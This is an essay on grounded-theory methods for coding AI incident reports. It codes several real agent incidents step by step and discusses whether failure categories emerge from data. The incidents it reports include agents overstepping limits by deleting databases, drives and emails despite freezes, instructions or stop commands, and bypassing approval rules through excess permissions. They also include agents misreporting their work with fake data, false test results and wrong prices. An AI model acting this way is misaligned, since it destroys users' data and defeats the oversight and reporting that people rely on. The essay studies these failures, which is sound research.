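# Grounded-theory coding of AI incident reports: whether failure categories can be found inductively and whether they hold across systems

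## Grounded theory and AI incident reports

Grounded theory is a method from sociology for building categories and explanations from qualitative data such as interviews, field notes and documents, instead of starting with a theory and collecting data to test it, as much of social science does. Some researchers now apply the method, or parts of it, to AI incident reports, which are free-text accounts of events in which a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. They want to learn which failures recur and what causes them from the reports themselves, instead of from a predefined list.

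An incident report can be as short as one sentence, as in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 2025 incident involving Amazon's Kiro. Kiro, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence), was assigned to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed the rule that two people must approve any change to production systems. A service of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, then went down in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

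The same few facts fit several classifications of this incident. It could count as a failure of access control, because the agent held permissions meant for a person, or equally as a failure of oversight, because a safeguard existed but did not constrain the agent. Someone who studies models might look at the agent's choice of action, and a customer would call it an outage caused by a system they had never used. Existing taxonomies do not settle which classification to use, because they classify different things. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some sort incidents by why they occurred and others by the harm that followed. Any count of how often such failures happen will therefore depend on the classification chosen.

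Most work on the question draws on two public collections. The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018, according to its founder Sean McGregor's 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. McGregor's team chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm, while "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not name events. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database counts alleged harms and near-harms as incidents and records anticipated harms separately as "issues". Several reports often describe the same incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident.

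The other collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC). Its editors select entries by hand and include controversies as well as incidents. In a snapshot that Wang and colleagues took on 17 June 2026, the AIID held 1,505 records and the AIAAIC 2,249, with some events in both. Each entry summarises a case and links to the press coverage behind it, but entries vary in what they record. The AIID offers optional taxonomies for labelling its incidents, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, nobody has applied any of them across the whole database. Most of the material is therefore still unsorted prose.

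### Where the method came from

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed grounded theory while studying dying in American hospitals in the early 1960s, when staff seldom spoke about death with seriously ill patients. In a variety of hospital settings, their team observed when and how professionals and patients learned that the patient was dying, and what they did with that knowledge. Kathy Charmaz, who studied under both men, recounts in *Constructing Grounded Theory* (2006) that they developed their analytic strategies during this work, through long conversations and exchanged notes. They then explained the strategies for others in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967).

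Quantitative research dominated American sociology by the mid-1960s, and its practitioners tended to treat interviews and observation as preliminary work, useful for designing a better survey. Glaser and Strauss wrote the book to challenge this view. They argued that qualitative analysis had its own logic and could produce theory. Glaser had trained at Columbia University under Paul Lazarsfeld, who had codified quantitative methods, and he wanted to do the same for qualitative ones. Strauss came from the Chicago tradition of field research, which was interested in how people interpret their situations and act on them. These two backgrounds explain why the method combines explicit procedure with attention to processes that unfold over time.

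Grounded theory can be used outside hospitals and on material other than interviews. In *Grounded Theory Research* (1990), Juliet Corbin and Strauss list newspapers, government documents, letters and books among the possible data, and say that analysts can code these in the same way as observations. On that basis, incident reports qualify too. However, a researcher using a database of reports can only look for more reports, and cannot go back with a better question as a researcher on a hospital ward could. In *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, Glaser (1965) allowed for the use of data that others had compiled, but warned that the way the categories fit together may be more contrived when the data are thin and the analyst cannot collect more.

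### The parts of the method

Coding means attaching labels to pieces of data. Corbin and Strauss divide it into three kinds, and their examples come from nursing.

In **open coding**, the analyst labels passages with short descriptions of what happens in them. For example, an observer might label several things a nurse does that seem aimed at easing a patient's distress as "comfort work", and then ask what types of comfort work there are and how long an episode lasts. If a later action doesn't fit the label, the observer creates a new one.

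**Axial coding** groups such codes into categories and relates these to one another as conditions, actions and consequences. For comfort work, the analyst asks when nurses do it, how they do it, and how it affects the patient. At this stage the analyst proposes hypotheses. Corbin and Strauss give the example that when cancer patients complain of pain and ask for relief, nurses offer touch and soothing talk as well as medication. If the next nurse does nothing of the kind, the analyst should find out why before discarding the hypothesis and, if a new condition explains the difference, add that condition. The analyst discards hypotheses that the data repeatedly fail to support.

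**Selective coding**, which some recent work calls theoretical coding, comes late in a study. The analyst picks one core category that captures what the whole study is about and relates all the others to it. Underdeveloped categories tend to become apparent at this stage, because a category with few known properties will connect to few others. The analyst can then return to the field or the notes to fill them in.

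**Constant comparison** connects these steps. Glaser's basic rule is that an analyst who codes an incident for a category must compare it with earlier incidents in that category before going on. In his example, nurses talking about dying patients made remarks such as "He was so young" or asked what the children would do without their mother. Comparing the remarks, Glaser and Strauss saw that each contained an estimate of how great a loss the death would be to the family, the patient's occupation or society, and they named the category "social loss". Further comparison revealed the category's properties. Nurses tended to give more attention to patients whose deaths they judged a high loss. They could see a patient's age at once, but revised their estimates as they learned about education and occupation. Over time, the analyst stops comparing incidents one by one and instead compares each new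 incident with the properties already found for the category.

Under a second rule, the analyst stops coding and writes a **memo** once ideas about a category start to distract from the next incident. Glaser expected this to happen after three or four incidents. Memos are the working notes in which the analyst develops the theory. Corbin and Strauss warn that a researcher who goes directly from coding to writing up loses much of the conceptual detail.

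In **theoretical sampling**, as Glaser and Strauss describe it in *Theoretical Sampling*, the researcher collects, codes and analyses data together, using the emerging theory to decide which data to seek next and where. The cases need not represent a population. A researcher who has noticed that nurses' work varies in intensity might go to an intensive care unit and then to home care, because the contrast should show what makes the work more or less intense. After the Kiro outage, a researcher would similarly look for an incident in which the agent had only narrow permissions of its own.

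This continues until **theoretical saturation**, the point at which new cases stop changing the categories. After Glaser and Strauss had established that nurses used age as the baseline for social loss, they stopped coding remarks that merely confirmed it. They still coded the case of an 85-year-old woman whom the staff considered a great loss, because her "wonderful personality" had outweighed her age. Researchers therefore judge saturation by the content of a category rather than the number of cases, and a case that doesn't fit can reopen a category that had seemed complete.

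A grounded theory can be substantive or formal. A **substantive theory** concerns one setting or kind of case, such as the care of dying patients. A **formal theory** concerns a general process, and the researcher builds it by comparing different settings. Glaser suggested that social loss could be developed into a formal theory of how professionals' values affect whom they serve first and how well. The analyst would need to add material from other professions and clients, not just reword the original findings in more general terms. Charmaz observes that most grounded theories are substantive. For AI, an account of coding agents inside cloud companies would be substantive, and an account of what happens when people delegate authority to machines of any kind would be formal.

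Grounded theory has three main versions. Glaser writes in *Conceptualization* that a concept names a pattern that runs through many incidents, and that the analyst must not force a preexisting concept onto them. Strauss and Corbin added more technical procedures and put more emphasis on verification. Glaser rejected these changes as a way of forcing data into preconceived categories. Charmaz holds that researchers construct theories out of their own dealings with people, perspectives and research practices, rather than discovering them.

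### Neighbouring methods, and what makes a theory

In AI papers, researchers often use the name "grounded theory" for two other methods of turning text into categories. Thematic analysis combines codes into themes, which are patterns of meaning that recur across a set of data. Qualitative content analysis sorts a large amount of text into a manageable number of categories, usually with a codebook (a list of codes with definitions and rules for applying them). Researchers who use it often measure how closely independent coders agree. In both methods, the categories may come from the data or from an existing scheme.

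In *Can I use TA?*, Braun and Clarke (2021) class these two as methods, meaning tools that a researcher can combine with various theoretical assumptions. They class grounded theory as a methodology, a framework that brings its own assumptions and elements of research design. The practical difference lies mostly in sampling and in the goal. A thematic analysis can report the patterns in a fixed set of documents, while a grounded theorist is supposed to let the analysis guide the choice of data and to arrive at an explanation. Braun and Clarke concede that the results can still look much alike.

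How a study measures agreement between coders is a clue to which tradition it belongs to. Many AI papers report Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two coders after a correction for chance. Glaser wrote in 1965 that constant comparison does not guarantee that two analysts with the same data will reach the same results, and he thought some looseness helped in generating theory. Corbin and Strauss were more demanding and held that a second investigator with the same perspective and general rules, working under similar conditions, should arrive at the same general scheme. Neither position makes kappa a test of the categories themselves. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* states that a high score may show only that two researchers have learned to code in the same way. A high score is still useful for an incident database, because several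 people have to apply the labels consistently, but it does not show whether other labels would have worked better.

A taxonomy divides a field into distinct categories that people can compare. A theory also relates the categories, explaining under what conditions something happens and what follows from it. Even for a single category, Corbin and Strauss require the analyst to go beyond grouping similar concepts under an abstract heading and work out the category's properties, the conditions that give rise to it and its consequences. A taxonomy might place the Kiro outage under "excessive permissions", beside other incidents with that label. A theory would need a claim, for example that an agent can escape safeguards that assume a human is behind the account it uses, and that its mistakes then reach customers before anyone can step in. That is a guess from one case and may well be wrong, but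 a researcher can test it on the next incident and use it to work out where else to expect trouble, which isn't possible with the label alone.

Many AI papers that cite grounded theory stop early by this standard. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) names grounded theory as its approach and applies all three kinds of coding to issue descriptions, execution logs and the code changes that repaired the faults. Its researchers worked in batches of 25 and revised their guidelines after each batch, which is close to constant comparison. In the selective stage, however, they grouped their sub-categories under several dimensions that match the components of an agent, such as its control loop and runtime environment, producing a taxonomy of 385 faults. Corbin and Strauss ask for one core category that accounts for the variation among the rest.

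*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) uses only open coding from grounded theory. Two researchers coded 150 incidents in systems with several interacting AI components, merged their codes into 23 failure modes (named, recurring ways of going wrong) and reached a kappa of 0.84 after reconciling differences. Wang and colleagues also present their work as a taxonomy, of 12 failure modes from 695 incidents, but go somewhat beyond a list by arguing that what a person can notice, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between points where a person is involved. A grounded theorist could build on this claim because it links a condition to its consequences.

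Corbin and Strauss warned in 1990 that researchers claim to use grounded theory after following only some of its procedures, and Charmaz made the same complaint in 2006. She also thought that a good analytic framework is a real contribution even without a theory, which seems right for some purposes. An engineer reviewing a design before launch may need only a list of 23 things to check. The list is less dependable for systems that differ from those in the sample, because a record of what went wrong in one group of systems gives little reason to expect the same failures elsewhere. According to Corbin and Strauss, a grounded theory generalises insofar as it specifies the conditions that lead, through what people do, to definite consequences.

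Grounded-theory coding of AI incident reports raises two questions. The first is whether coders can derive failure categories from the reports themselves, given that journalists and database editors have already described each event in their own terms and the coders have usually read existing taxonomies. The second is whether categories derived this way hold for systems other than those the reports describe.

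## Coding seven incident reports step by step

Seeing real reports coded makes both questions easier to judge. The seven incidents used here are all among the 695 that Wang and colleagues analysed. The codes and categories only illustrate the procedure. A real study would need far more cases and at least a second coder.

### Open coding

The most detailed of the seven reports is a Washington Post article, *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on its own, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched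 to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

An analyst could label the step from finding eggs to paying for them as "turns a search into a purchase". OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, so "skips a required confirmation" also fits. Fowler might have noticed the checkout page if he had stayed at his desk, which suggests a third label, "nobody is watching". The passage about the saved credit cards gets no label for now.

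According to the AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 1028*, the user requested a price comparison and did not authorise a transaction. That is accurate, but it omits Fowler's permission to add eggs to an order, which some coders would count as partial authorisation. It also omits his walking away, so a coder who read only the summary could not have produced the third code.

Four of the other reports concern deleted data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent also produced fake data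 and false test results, and it wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the database, which delayed the recovery.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live production database on 24 April 2026 to an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that it then deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without stopping to ask for help. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes months of lost data and a 30-hour outage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* adds that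 Railway later helped to recover the data, so a coder who read only the other two reports might wrongly write "loss is permanent".

A developer who used Google's coding tool Antigravity in November 2025 does seem to have lost data permanently. He asked it to clear a project's cache. It instead ran a delete command on his entire D: drive, and recovery largely failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026). TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* attributes the command to the tool's Turbo mode, in which it acted without checking with him. Windows Central reported that when he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had targeted the root of the drive by mistake.

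The fourth deletion happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, in February 2026. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to seek approval before acting. By her account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to make room for more. It began deleting emails and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

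Accounts of the damage differ. The title of the database record describes only an attempt to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deletions, and Wang and colleagues put the number at more than 200. Yue described watching the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, so it seems safe to apply a code for destroyed data.

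No files disappeared in the remaining two incidents. In January 2025 Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, summarized a BBC story about Luke Littler winning a darts semi-final. The resulting notification said he had won the championship, though he had not yet played the final, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. The notification appeared to come from the BBC, which complained, and Apple promised an update, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025).

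In the last report, from November 2017, an Amazon Alexa speaker in Oliver Haberstroh's flat near Hamburg began playing loud music at around 2 a.m. while he was out. Neighbours called the police, who broke in and turned it off. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 33* describes the music as starting without any instruction, which suggests the code "starts by itself". Amazon disagreed, telling another outlet, according to NDTV, that someone had activated the speaker remotely through the customer's own music app. In The Register's *Alexa, please cause the cops to raid my home* (2017), the device's log shows Spotify starting three minutes after Haberstroh left, and the reporter guesses that he set it off from his phone by accident. "Starts without a known command" is a weaker claim and fits all of these accounts.

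| Incident | Open codes |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | turns a search into a purchase; skips a required confirmation; nobody is watching |
| Replit | breaks a standing order; destroys data; misreports its own work |
| PocketOS | deletes to get past an obstacle; destroys data; could not stop it |
| Antigravity | hits a wider target than the one named; runs without asking; destroys data |
| OpenClaw | loses an instruction; destroys data; could not stop it |
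| Alexa | starts without a known command; nobody is watching |
| Apple Intelligence | announces a false result; goes out under another's name |

### Splitting a code

"Could not stop it" appears twice in the table, for PocketOS and for OpenClaw. Glaser's rule requires the analyst to compare the two incidents before going on, and they have little in common. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have reacted in time, even with a working stop button. In the OpenClaw incident, Yue had time to act. She sent one command after another as she watched her emails disappear, but the commands had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to end the process.

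The difference also matters for prevention. PocketOS needed a safeguard before the deletion, such as a request for approval or a delay during which Railway kept the data. Yue needed a way to halt the agent that didn't depend on it acting on her messages. The analyst therefore replaces the code with two, "no time to stop it" and "stop command ignored". Wang and colleagues separated the same two kinds of failure in their codebook because the incidents differed in what the user could have done.

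The analyst then has to recheck the other reports. Antigravity's deletion was a single command that the developer discovered afterwards, so it gets the code "no time to stop it". The darts notification gets the same code because it reached readers without a pause for anyone to check it. Lemkin also learned of a deletion only after it was complete, but it isn't clear how long it took, so the analyst should withhold the code rather than guess.

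Operator and Alexa fit neither code. Fowler had several minutes in which he could have intervened, and Haberstroh's speaker played for more than an hour, but nobody who could easily have stopped either system knew what it was doing. "Nobody is watching" now looks like part of the same category. At this point the analyst should stop and write a memo, which might go as follows:

> Stopping a system takes someone who notices, enough time, and a command that works. No one noticed in the Operator and Alexa cases, there was too little time in the PocketOS case, and the command didn't work in the OpenClaw case. Would it have helped Fowler to stay at his desk? The next case to look for is one where someone was watching, had time and still did nothing.

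The Alexa incident is a less certain example than the memo implies. Wang and colleagues describe Haberstroh as unable to use his phone to stop the music, which would make "stop command ignored" the better code. In The Register's version, he knew nothing about the music until he came home and his keys no longer worked. Two careful coders could disagree about this incident just because they had read different accounts of it.

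### Axial coding

Strauss and Corbin's scheme for axial coding has six parts. The analyst chooses a phenomenon, the central event that the other codes relate to, and then looks for what led to it, what people did about it and how things turned out. The other two parts, context and intervening conditions, are easy to confuse. Context means the particulars of the event itself, such as its speed, while intervening conditions are the wider circumstances that help or hinder people's response.

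| Part | What it covers | In the seven reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal conditions | Events and circumstances that lead to the phenomenon | The system already has the access it needs, such as a mailbox or a shopping account. Nothing prevents it from using that access, or only an instruction does. |
| Phenomenon | The central event | An action takes effect although the person entitled to decide on it has not agreed. |
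| Context | Particulars of the event | Duration, from seconds to more than an hour; what the action touches; whether anyone can undo it. |
| Intervening conditions | Wider circumstances that help or hinder a response | Whether anyone is watching; whether a stop control works independently of the agent; whether backups survive; whether the system's own reports are true. |
| Actions | What people do in response | Yue ends the process at her computer; police enter the flat; Railway helps to restore data; the BBC complains. |
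| Consequences | What follows from the actions, or from a failure to act | Lost files, a 30-hour outage, a $31.43 charge, a broken door, a false sports result; promises from vendors to improve safeguards. |

Strauss and Corbin designed the scheme for studies of people, and an AI agent can fit into it in more than one place. In the table, the agent's behaviour is the phenomenon, and "actions" are only what humans do in response. An analyst could instead treat the PocketOS agent as the one responding. The credential mismatch would then be the phenomenon, the deletion would be the action, and the outage would be the consequence. This might suit a study of how agents deal with obstacles, but it has no obvious place for Yue's run to her computer.

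The causal conditions are the least certain part of the table. The reports describe fairly well what each system had access to, but they explain poorly why it acted as it did. Several include the agent's own explanation, such as the PocketOS agent's later admission that it had violated every principle it had been given. A coder should be wary of using such statements as evidence of a cause. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be restored, which was easy to check, and there is little reason to trust an agent's account of its own motives more than that. Wang and colleagues likewise based their categories on observable evidence rather than inferred intentions.

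Once the table is filled in, the analyst can propose how the parts relate. One hypothesis is that an AI system acts without consent when it already has access and nothing stronger than an instruction restricts it. The Replit freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still violate the prohibition. Yue's request that the agent seek approval was also only an instruction, which the agent lost.

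### Choosing a core category

The most frequent code, "destroys data", is a candidate for the core category, but it covers only four of the seven incidents and does not fit those involving eggs or darts. "Loss of control" covers all seven, but it is so general that it would fit almost any accident involving a machine.

The phenomenon from the table, renamed "acting without consent", is a better candidate. Lemkin had refused consent in advance, and Yue had told the agent to ask for it each time. Fowler had agreed only to a search. The PocketOS agent's task was in staging, and the Antigravity user had agreed to delete only one folder. It is less obvious who was entitled to decide on the darts notification, but a BBC editor would have a good claim, since the false result went out under the BBC's name.

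"Hits a wider target than the one named" and "turns a search into a purchase" then become ways of going beyond what someone agreed to. "Nobody is watching", "no time to stop it" and "stop command ignored" explain why the person could not withhold consent once the action had begun. "Misreports its own work" matters later, because Lemkin could not make a sound decision about recovery while he believed it was impossible.

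The Alexa incident fits the consent category least well. If Amazon was right, the speaker was following a command from the app on Haberstroh's own phone. The analyst could define consent so that accidental commands don't count, or accept that the category doesn't cover this case. Seven incidents are too few to justify either choice, so the analyst should first look for other accidental commands. NDTV's story mentions one, from a parrot that ordered gift boxes through Alexa by imitating its owner.

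### Kiro as an eighth case

In the first seven incidents, the safeguard was either absent or dependent on the system's own compliance. Under theoretical sampling, the next incident should therefore be one with a safeguard outside the system. Amazon's Kiro outage of December 2025 fits because it involved a two-person approval rule. If the hypothesis were complete, that rule should have prevented the outage.

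It did not, because Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), human error had made those permissions wider than expected. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent then chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Corbin and Strauss would have the analyst keep the hypothesis and add the new condition. The revised hypothesis is that a system acts without consent when it has access and no barrier stops it, either because the barrier is only an instruction or because the system's credentials let it through. The analyst also takes a new code from Kiro, "holds more authority than the task needs", and rereads the earlier reports with it in mind. The PocketOS agent had used a token that, according to Wang and colleagues, was issued for managing internet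 domains but could also delete production data. The code also fits the previously unlabeled passage in Fowler's story about the credit cards saved with his grocery accounts.

Amazon rejects part of this account. In its public statement, it blamed user error and a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) includes both versions and still lists the service's customers among those harmed.

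The new code applies in either version, since both sides agree that the permissions were too wide. It is less clear whether "acting without consent" also applies. An engineer had allowed Kiro to make changes, so the missing approval was a second reviewer's, and the agent never dealt with that reviewer. The analyst would have to widen the definition from the user's consent to any approval that the organisation requires. The study is far from saturation, because one additional case changes both the hypothesis and the definition of the core category.

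### The same codes grouped by harm

An analyst with a different interest, such as an insurer or a consumer regulator, might group the same codes by the kind of harm that resulted. Each code appears under every kind of harm caused by incidents with that code, so some appear more than once.

| Type of harm | Incidents | Codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost data | Replit, PocketOS, Antigravity, OpenClaw | destroys data; breaks a standing order; loses an instruction; deletes to get past an obstacle; hits a wider target than the one named; runs without asking; holds more authority than the task needs; no time to stop it; stop command ignored |
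| Interrupted service | PocketOS, Kiro | holds more authority than the task needs; deletes to get past an obstacle; no time to stop it |
| Lost money | Operator | turns a search into a purchase; skips a required confirmation; holds more authority than the task needs; nobody is watching |
| Disturbance and property damage | Alexa | starts without a known command; nobody is watching |
| False information | Apple Intelligence, Replit, Operator | announces a false result; goes out under another's name; misreports its own work; no time to stop it |

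Operator is in the last row because it reported the price of its purchase as $19.68, well below the true total. This detail did not matter under the first scheme, but an analyst looking for false information will notice it and add the code "misreports its own work" to the incident. The other codes are the same and are attached to the same passages, and neither table contradicts the reports.

The two schemes nevertheless lead to different conclusions. The second groups PocketOS and OpenClaw together because data was lost in both, so an analyst who had started from harm might never have split "could not stop it". The core category would naturally be something like "damage that outlasts the error", leading to advice to keep backups out of the agent's reach and make purchases refundable. The first scheme leads to advice about permissions, approval steps and stop controls.

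A ready-made scheme gives a third result. The AI Incident Database displays labels that software assigned from an MIT taxonomy of AI risks. Its records for Replit, PocketOS, Antigravity, Operator, Alexa and Kiro all have the same label, "Lack of capability or robustness". The label is defensible for most of them, though perhaps not for Alexa if Amazon's explanation is right. But it puts an unwanted grocery order in the same class as the loss of a company's database and does not distinguish their causes. The reports do not determine which of the three schemes an analyst should use.

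### Measuring agreement between two coders

Once a team has settled on a codebook, it can measure how consistently people apply its codes. In a hypothetical example, two coders independently read 50 reports and decide whether the code "no time to stop it" applies to each.

| | Second coder applies the code | Second coder does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First coder applies the code** | 8 | 3 | 11 |
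| **First coder does not** | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| **Total** | 11 | 39 | 50 |

The coders agree on 8 + 36 = 44 reports, so their raw agreement is 44/50 = 0.88. This sounds impressive, but most of it comes from reports to which neither coder applied the code. With a rare code, two people will often agree on its absence even if they apply it at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

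Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder applied the code to 11 of the 50 reports, a rate of 0.22, and withheld it from the other 0.78. If they had worked at random at those rates, both would have applied it to 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.048 of the reports and both would have withheld it from 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.608, for a chance agreement of 0.657. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.657) / (1 − 0.657), or about 0.65, which means the coders achieved roughly 65% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

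Kappa depends heavily on how common the code is. If both coders had applied it to 22 reports and neither to 22, with the same six disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.88, but chance agreement would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.76. If both had applied it to just one report and neither to 43, kappa would be only 0.18. A failure mode that appears only a few times in a database can therefore have a low kappa because of a handful of disagreements.

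Suppose that in all six contested reports, the coder who did not choose "no time to stop it" chose "stop command ignored". The team could then remove all six disagreements by merging the two codes back into "could not stop it". Kappa would go up, but the codebook would lose the distinction that separated PocketOS from OpenClaw. The team would do better to reread the six reports first. If the coders had relied on different accounts of the same event, as could easily happen with Alexa, the definitions may be fine and the codebook may only need a rule about which source to follow.

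## Whether categories emerge from reports or are brought to them

The same seven incidents could be grouped by missing consent or by type of harm, and the reports fitted both groupings equally well, so the choice between them had to depend on something other than the reports. In the strictest version of grounded theory, analysts bring no categories, and the categories "emerge" as they compare the data. Critics reply that analysts always bring some categories, and that saying categories "emerge" hides this.

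Glaser and Strauss's 1967 book offers support for both positions. Kelle (2005), in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*, quotes their advice to ignore the literature on the area under study so that it doesn't contaminate the categories. He also quotes their statement that a researcher is not a blank slate and needs a perspective to see which data are relevant. They called the ability to see data in theoretical terms "theoretical sensitivity", but gave little guidance on how to use it without forcing ideas onto the data. They later wrote separate rules that conflicted with each other.

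### The dispute over axial coding

Glaser's solution, in 1978, was a long list of "coding families", groups of general terms for relating codes to one another. One family contains causes, conditions and consequences, another contains terms of degree such as limit and extent, and a third contains cultural terms such as norms and values. The analyst tries whichever family seems to suit the data.

Strauss preferred a single scheme. He had noticed that beginners tended to just paraphrase sentences from their data, so in 1987 he gave them four things to look for: conditions, interaction among the people involved, their strategies, and consequences. He and Corbin expanded these into the six-part scheme of axial coding in 1990. In Kelle's example, a researcher using it to study chronic pain would identify the situations in which patients have to act and the ways they manage their pain, then examine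 which patients use which strategy under what conditions. According to Bryant's *Grounded Theory and Pragmatism* (2009), Strauss and Corbin wrote for students who might know nothing about qualitative research, because they saw an unmet demand for a manual.

Glaser responded with *Basics of Grounded Theory Analysis* (1992), subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*. He objected that axial coding forces categories onto data. He wanted researchers to enter the field without a research question, in a state of "abstract wonderment" about what was going on, and not to read the literature on the area. Bryant thinks Glaser had some justification, since readers could easily take Strauss and Corbin's book for a mechanical recipe that leaves out the researcher's part in the results.

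The AI incidents give the charge some support. An analyst will feel obliged to fill the scheme's row for causal conditions, even though the reports about Replit and PocketOS hardly explain why the agents acted as they did. The analyst must also decide whether an agent's behaviour is the central event or a response, a choice that the reports don't settle and that changes the resulting theory.

Glaser's alternative was to rely on constant comparison. Glaser and Holton (2004) argue in *Remodeling Grounded Theory* that even a concept as general as "context" should enter the analysis only if constant comparison supports it. The analyst finds the core category first, then turns to the literature and treats it as more data. Another researcher, Kathryn May, wrote that theory does not "magically emerge" and that analysts piece it together through questioning and conjecture. Glaser replied that she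 had overlooked constant comparison and preferred to force the data.

Glaser also decided what matters by looking for the main concern of the people under study, and he and Holton say there always is one. Part of their evidence is the case of a doctoral student who wanted to study how people put their practice into context and did not care about the main concerns of clinical social workers. Glaser considered this forcing, and under his guidance she let the main concern emerge. It is hard to know how much of the result came from her data rather than from his guidance.

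The rule is also difficult to apply to a collection of incident reports. The people in these reports mostly never met, so they are less likely than staff on a hospital ward to share a concern. Fowler had paid for eggs he hadn't ordered, the BBC was worried about its reputation, and Amazon wanted to show that its agent was not to blame. An analyst looking for the main concern would have to choose among these.

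Strauss and Corbin's approach became less strict over time. Nelson (2015), in *Navigating grounded theory*, notes that the 2008 edition of their book describes a study's outcome as one "analytic story" among several the data might support.

### Kelle's assessment

Kelle criticises both sides, but Glaser more. Glaser's coding families are themselves concepts that the analyst has before seeing any data. Strübing, a sociologist at Tübingen, also finds Glaser's reliance on general social theory inconsistent with his distrust of prior knowledge. On Kelle's reading, both founders let analysts bring concepts to the data, but they disagreed about whether to use one small set every time or to choose from a large stock as needed.

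The large stock of general terms is hard to use because an analyst who has the word "cause" still has to work out which events are causes. Almost anything that varies with the outcome could qualify. For the PocketOS deletion, the candidates include the credential mismatch, the token, the model and the missing confirmation step. To choose among them, the analyst needs some knowledge of how cloud systems work, which the general terms don't provide.

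Strauss and Corbin's scheme draws on the pragmatist philosophy of John Dewey and George Herbert Mead, which biases it toward people pursuing goals. Kelle therefore takes Glaser's suspicion seriously but considers it exaggerated, because the scheme's underlying idea of action is broad enough to fit most sociological theories. The scheme is less suitable for studying large structures. An analyst who suspects that competition between AI companies explains many failures could include that competition only as an intervening condition, which has a marginal role in the scheme.

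Trying to read data without any prior concepts also causes problems. Kelle describes a group of junior researchers who asked him for advice after they had tried to read their interviews this way. Afraid of missing something, they treated every word as significant, wrote memos on marginal details and ended up with more material than they could handle.

Glaser wrote in 1992 that grounded theory looks for what is and "therefore needs no test". If categories emerge from the data whenever the researcher follows the method, nobody can show that they are wrong. Glaser and Holton make a more moderate claim, that the method produces a set of plausible hypotheses that new data can modify. But they also write that the method "cannot fail", and they regard a deliberate search for negative cases as probably forcing categories onto the data. Strübing objects that Glaser wrongly assumed verification belongs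 only to research that begins with a hypothesis.

Kelle proposes judging a concept by its empirical content, meaning how much it rules out. "Role expectations" rules out almost nothing, so an analyst can ask who expects what of whom in nearly any setting. "Emotional labour", which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild developed in studying flight attendants, has more content, because some jobs do not involve it. Because concepts with less content can distort the data less, Kelle would have analysts start with those, preferably from several competing theories, and make them more specific as they read. By this standard, "conditions" and "consequences" are fairly safe starting points for coding AI incidents, and a detailed list of failure modes is riskier.

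### The ugly duckling theorem

Even if coders could forget everything they knew, they could not form categories by comparison alone. Comparison produces categories only if some incidents are more alike than others, and how alike they are depends on which features count.

The pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe stated this problem in 1969 as the ugly duckling theorem. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* presents it as the claim that any two different things share as many possible predicates as any other two. A predicate is anything that can be true of a thing, such as "destroys data". If similarity depends on the number of shared predicates, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

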